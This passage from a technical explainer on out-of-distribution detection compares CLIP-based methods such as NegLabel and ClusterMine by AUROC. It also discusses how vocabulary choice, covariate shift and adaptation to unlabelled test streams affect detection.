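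Researchers choose the lists in different ways. Some have used the actual names of the test's unfamiliar classes, which, as Adaloglou and colleagues point out, makes the task much easier. NegLabel starts from the known names and searches a large vocabulary for the names least similar to them. Adaloglou and colleagues' own method, ClusterMine, needs neither the known names nor those of the unfamiliar classes. It clusters the familiar images by their CLIP features and finds the best-fitting word for each image. The most common word in each cluster becomes a known name, and the rest of the vocabulary serves as the unknown names.

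They compared these methods on a large CLIP model, with ImageNet as the familiar data and the nouns and adjectives in WordNet as the vocabulary. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Method | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Average over six datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum concept matching | 88.8% | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| NegLabel, 10,000 unknown names | 88.7% | 82.7% | 89.3% |
| NegLabel, 40,000 unknown names | 90.3% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
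| ClusterMine | 92.9% | 91.5% | 94.6% |

These are large improvements, since no detector in Yang and colleagues' tests of convolutional networks scored above 81% on ImageNet-OOD. But at the FPR95 threshold, ClusterMine still accepted 38% of the ImageNet-OOD images and 30% of the NINCO images.

NegLabel's results fit the seal example. The method selects names unlike the known ones, so a short list is likely to leave out the closely related classes that make up ImageNet-OOD. Extending the list to 40,000 names raised NegLabel's AUROC on that benchmark by almost six points. ClusterMine keeps every name it hasn't assigned to the familiar images.

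The choice of vocabulary probably makes the test easier. ImageNet-OOD's class names also come from WordNet, so each new class's name is among ClusterMine's unknown names unless ClusterMine mistakenly assigns it to the familiar images. The result is good evidence that CLIP can recognise thousands of things outside a given list, but weaker evidence about classes missing from the vocabulary.

The name "dog" applies to both photographs and sketches of dogs, which could make these detectors robust to covariate shift. Adaloglou and colleagues report that ClusterMine is robust to most of the altered versions of ImageNet they tested, which include corrupted photographs, sketches and renditions. They also report that NegLabel's creators found NegLabel more robust than maximum concept matching. This robustness depends on the model having learned from pictures in many styles, so less common kinds of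 image, such as microscope images of tissue, may be harder.

It is also unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for a model trained on a large part of the web. CLIP's training data almost certainly includes fur seals and handwritten letters, even though they are not on the list of known names. In effect, its training was outlier exposure on a huge scale, with captions, so the theorems about learning without OOD examples don't apply to it. Engineers can redraw the boundary by editing the list, which is convenient when the classes change, but this doesn't test how the model handles something truly new, such as a machine part that nobody has photographed. Names also don't help when the image itself is ambiguous, because a circle matches "the digit zero" and "the letter O" equally well.

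### Learning from unlabelled test inputs

A detector in use also receives the inputs it has to judge, though without labels. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses them to follow, as the stream changes, a direction in feature space that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

The earlier example, in which OOD inputs had a mean of 3 in one unknown coordinate out of 784, shows how much it helps to know the direction of the shift. Suppose half of 100 unlabelled inputs are OOD. The shifted coordinate then averages about 1.5, while the other averages typically stay within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. This makes the shifted coordinate easy to identify, and scoring inputs along it gives an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the squared distance.

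This requires enough OOD inputs. If only 1% are OOD, the average of the shifted coordinate rises by 0.03. Even after 10,000 inputs, the largest of the other averages would often be that high by chance. A mail sorter that receives an occasional letter would need a very long stream to find the direction this way, and by then the handwriting or the scanner might have changed.

Garov and Chaudhuri propose using unlabelled batches to get more positive theoretical results, and note that a batch can reveal the share of OOD inputs. This would help with the circle, because if most characters in a batch are unmistakable letters like K, the next circle is probably an O. But this works only if the detector can already recognise some letters.

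AdaNeg, an extension of NegLabel, combines names with the stream of test inputs by updating its unknown names as more unfamiliar images arrive. Adaloglou and colleagues report that ClusterMine did better on near-OOD benchmarks without using the stream, so adapting to the test inputs doesn't always help. A detector that learns from its own decisions can also reinforce its mistakes. If it accepts some Os as zeros and updates its representation of a zero to match, it becomes more likely to accept the next O.

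It is also impossible to tell from an unlabelled stream alone whether a group that differs from the training data belongs to a new class. Suppose half the characters in a batch differ from the training digits along one direction. They could be letters or digits written with a thicker pen. If both changes shift the features in the same way, the unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, but the detector should reject the letters and accept the digits. A clerk could tell which they are by looking at a few of the images.
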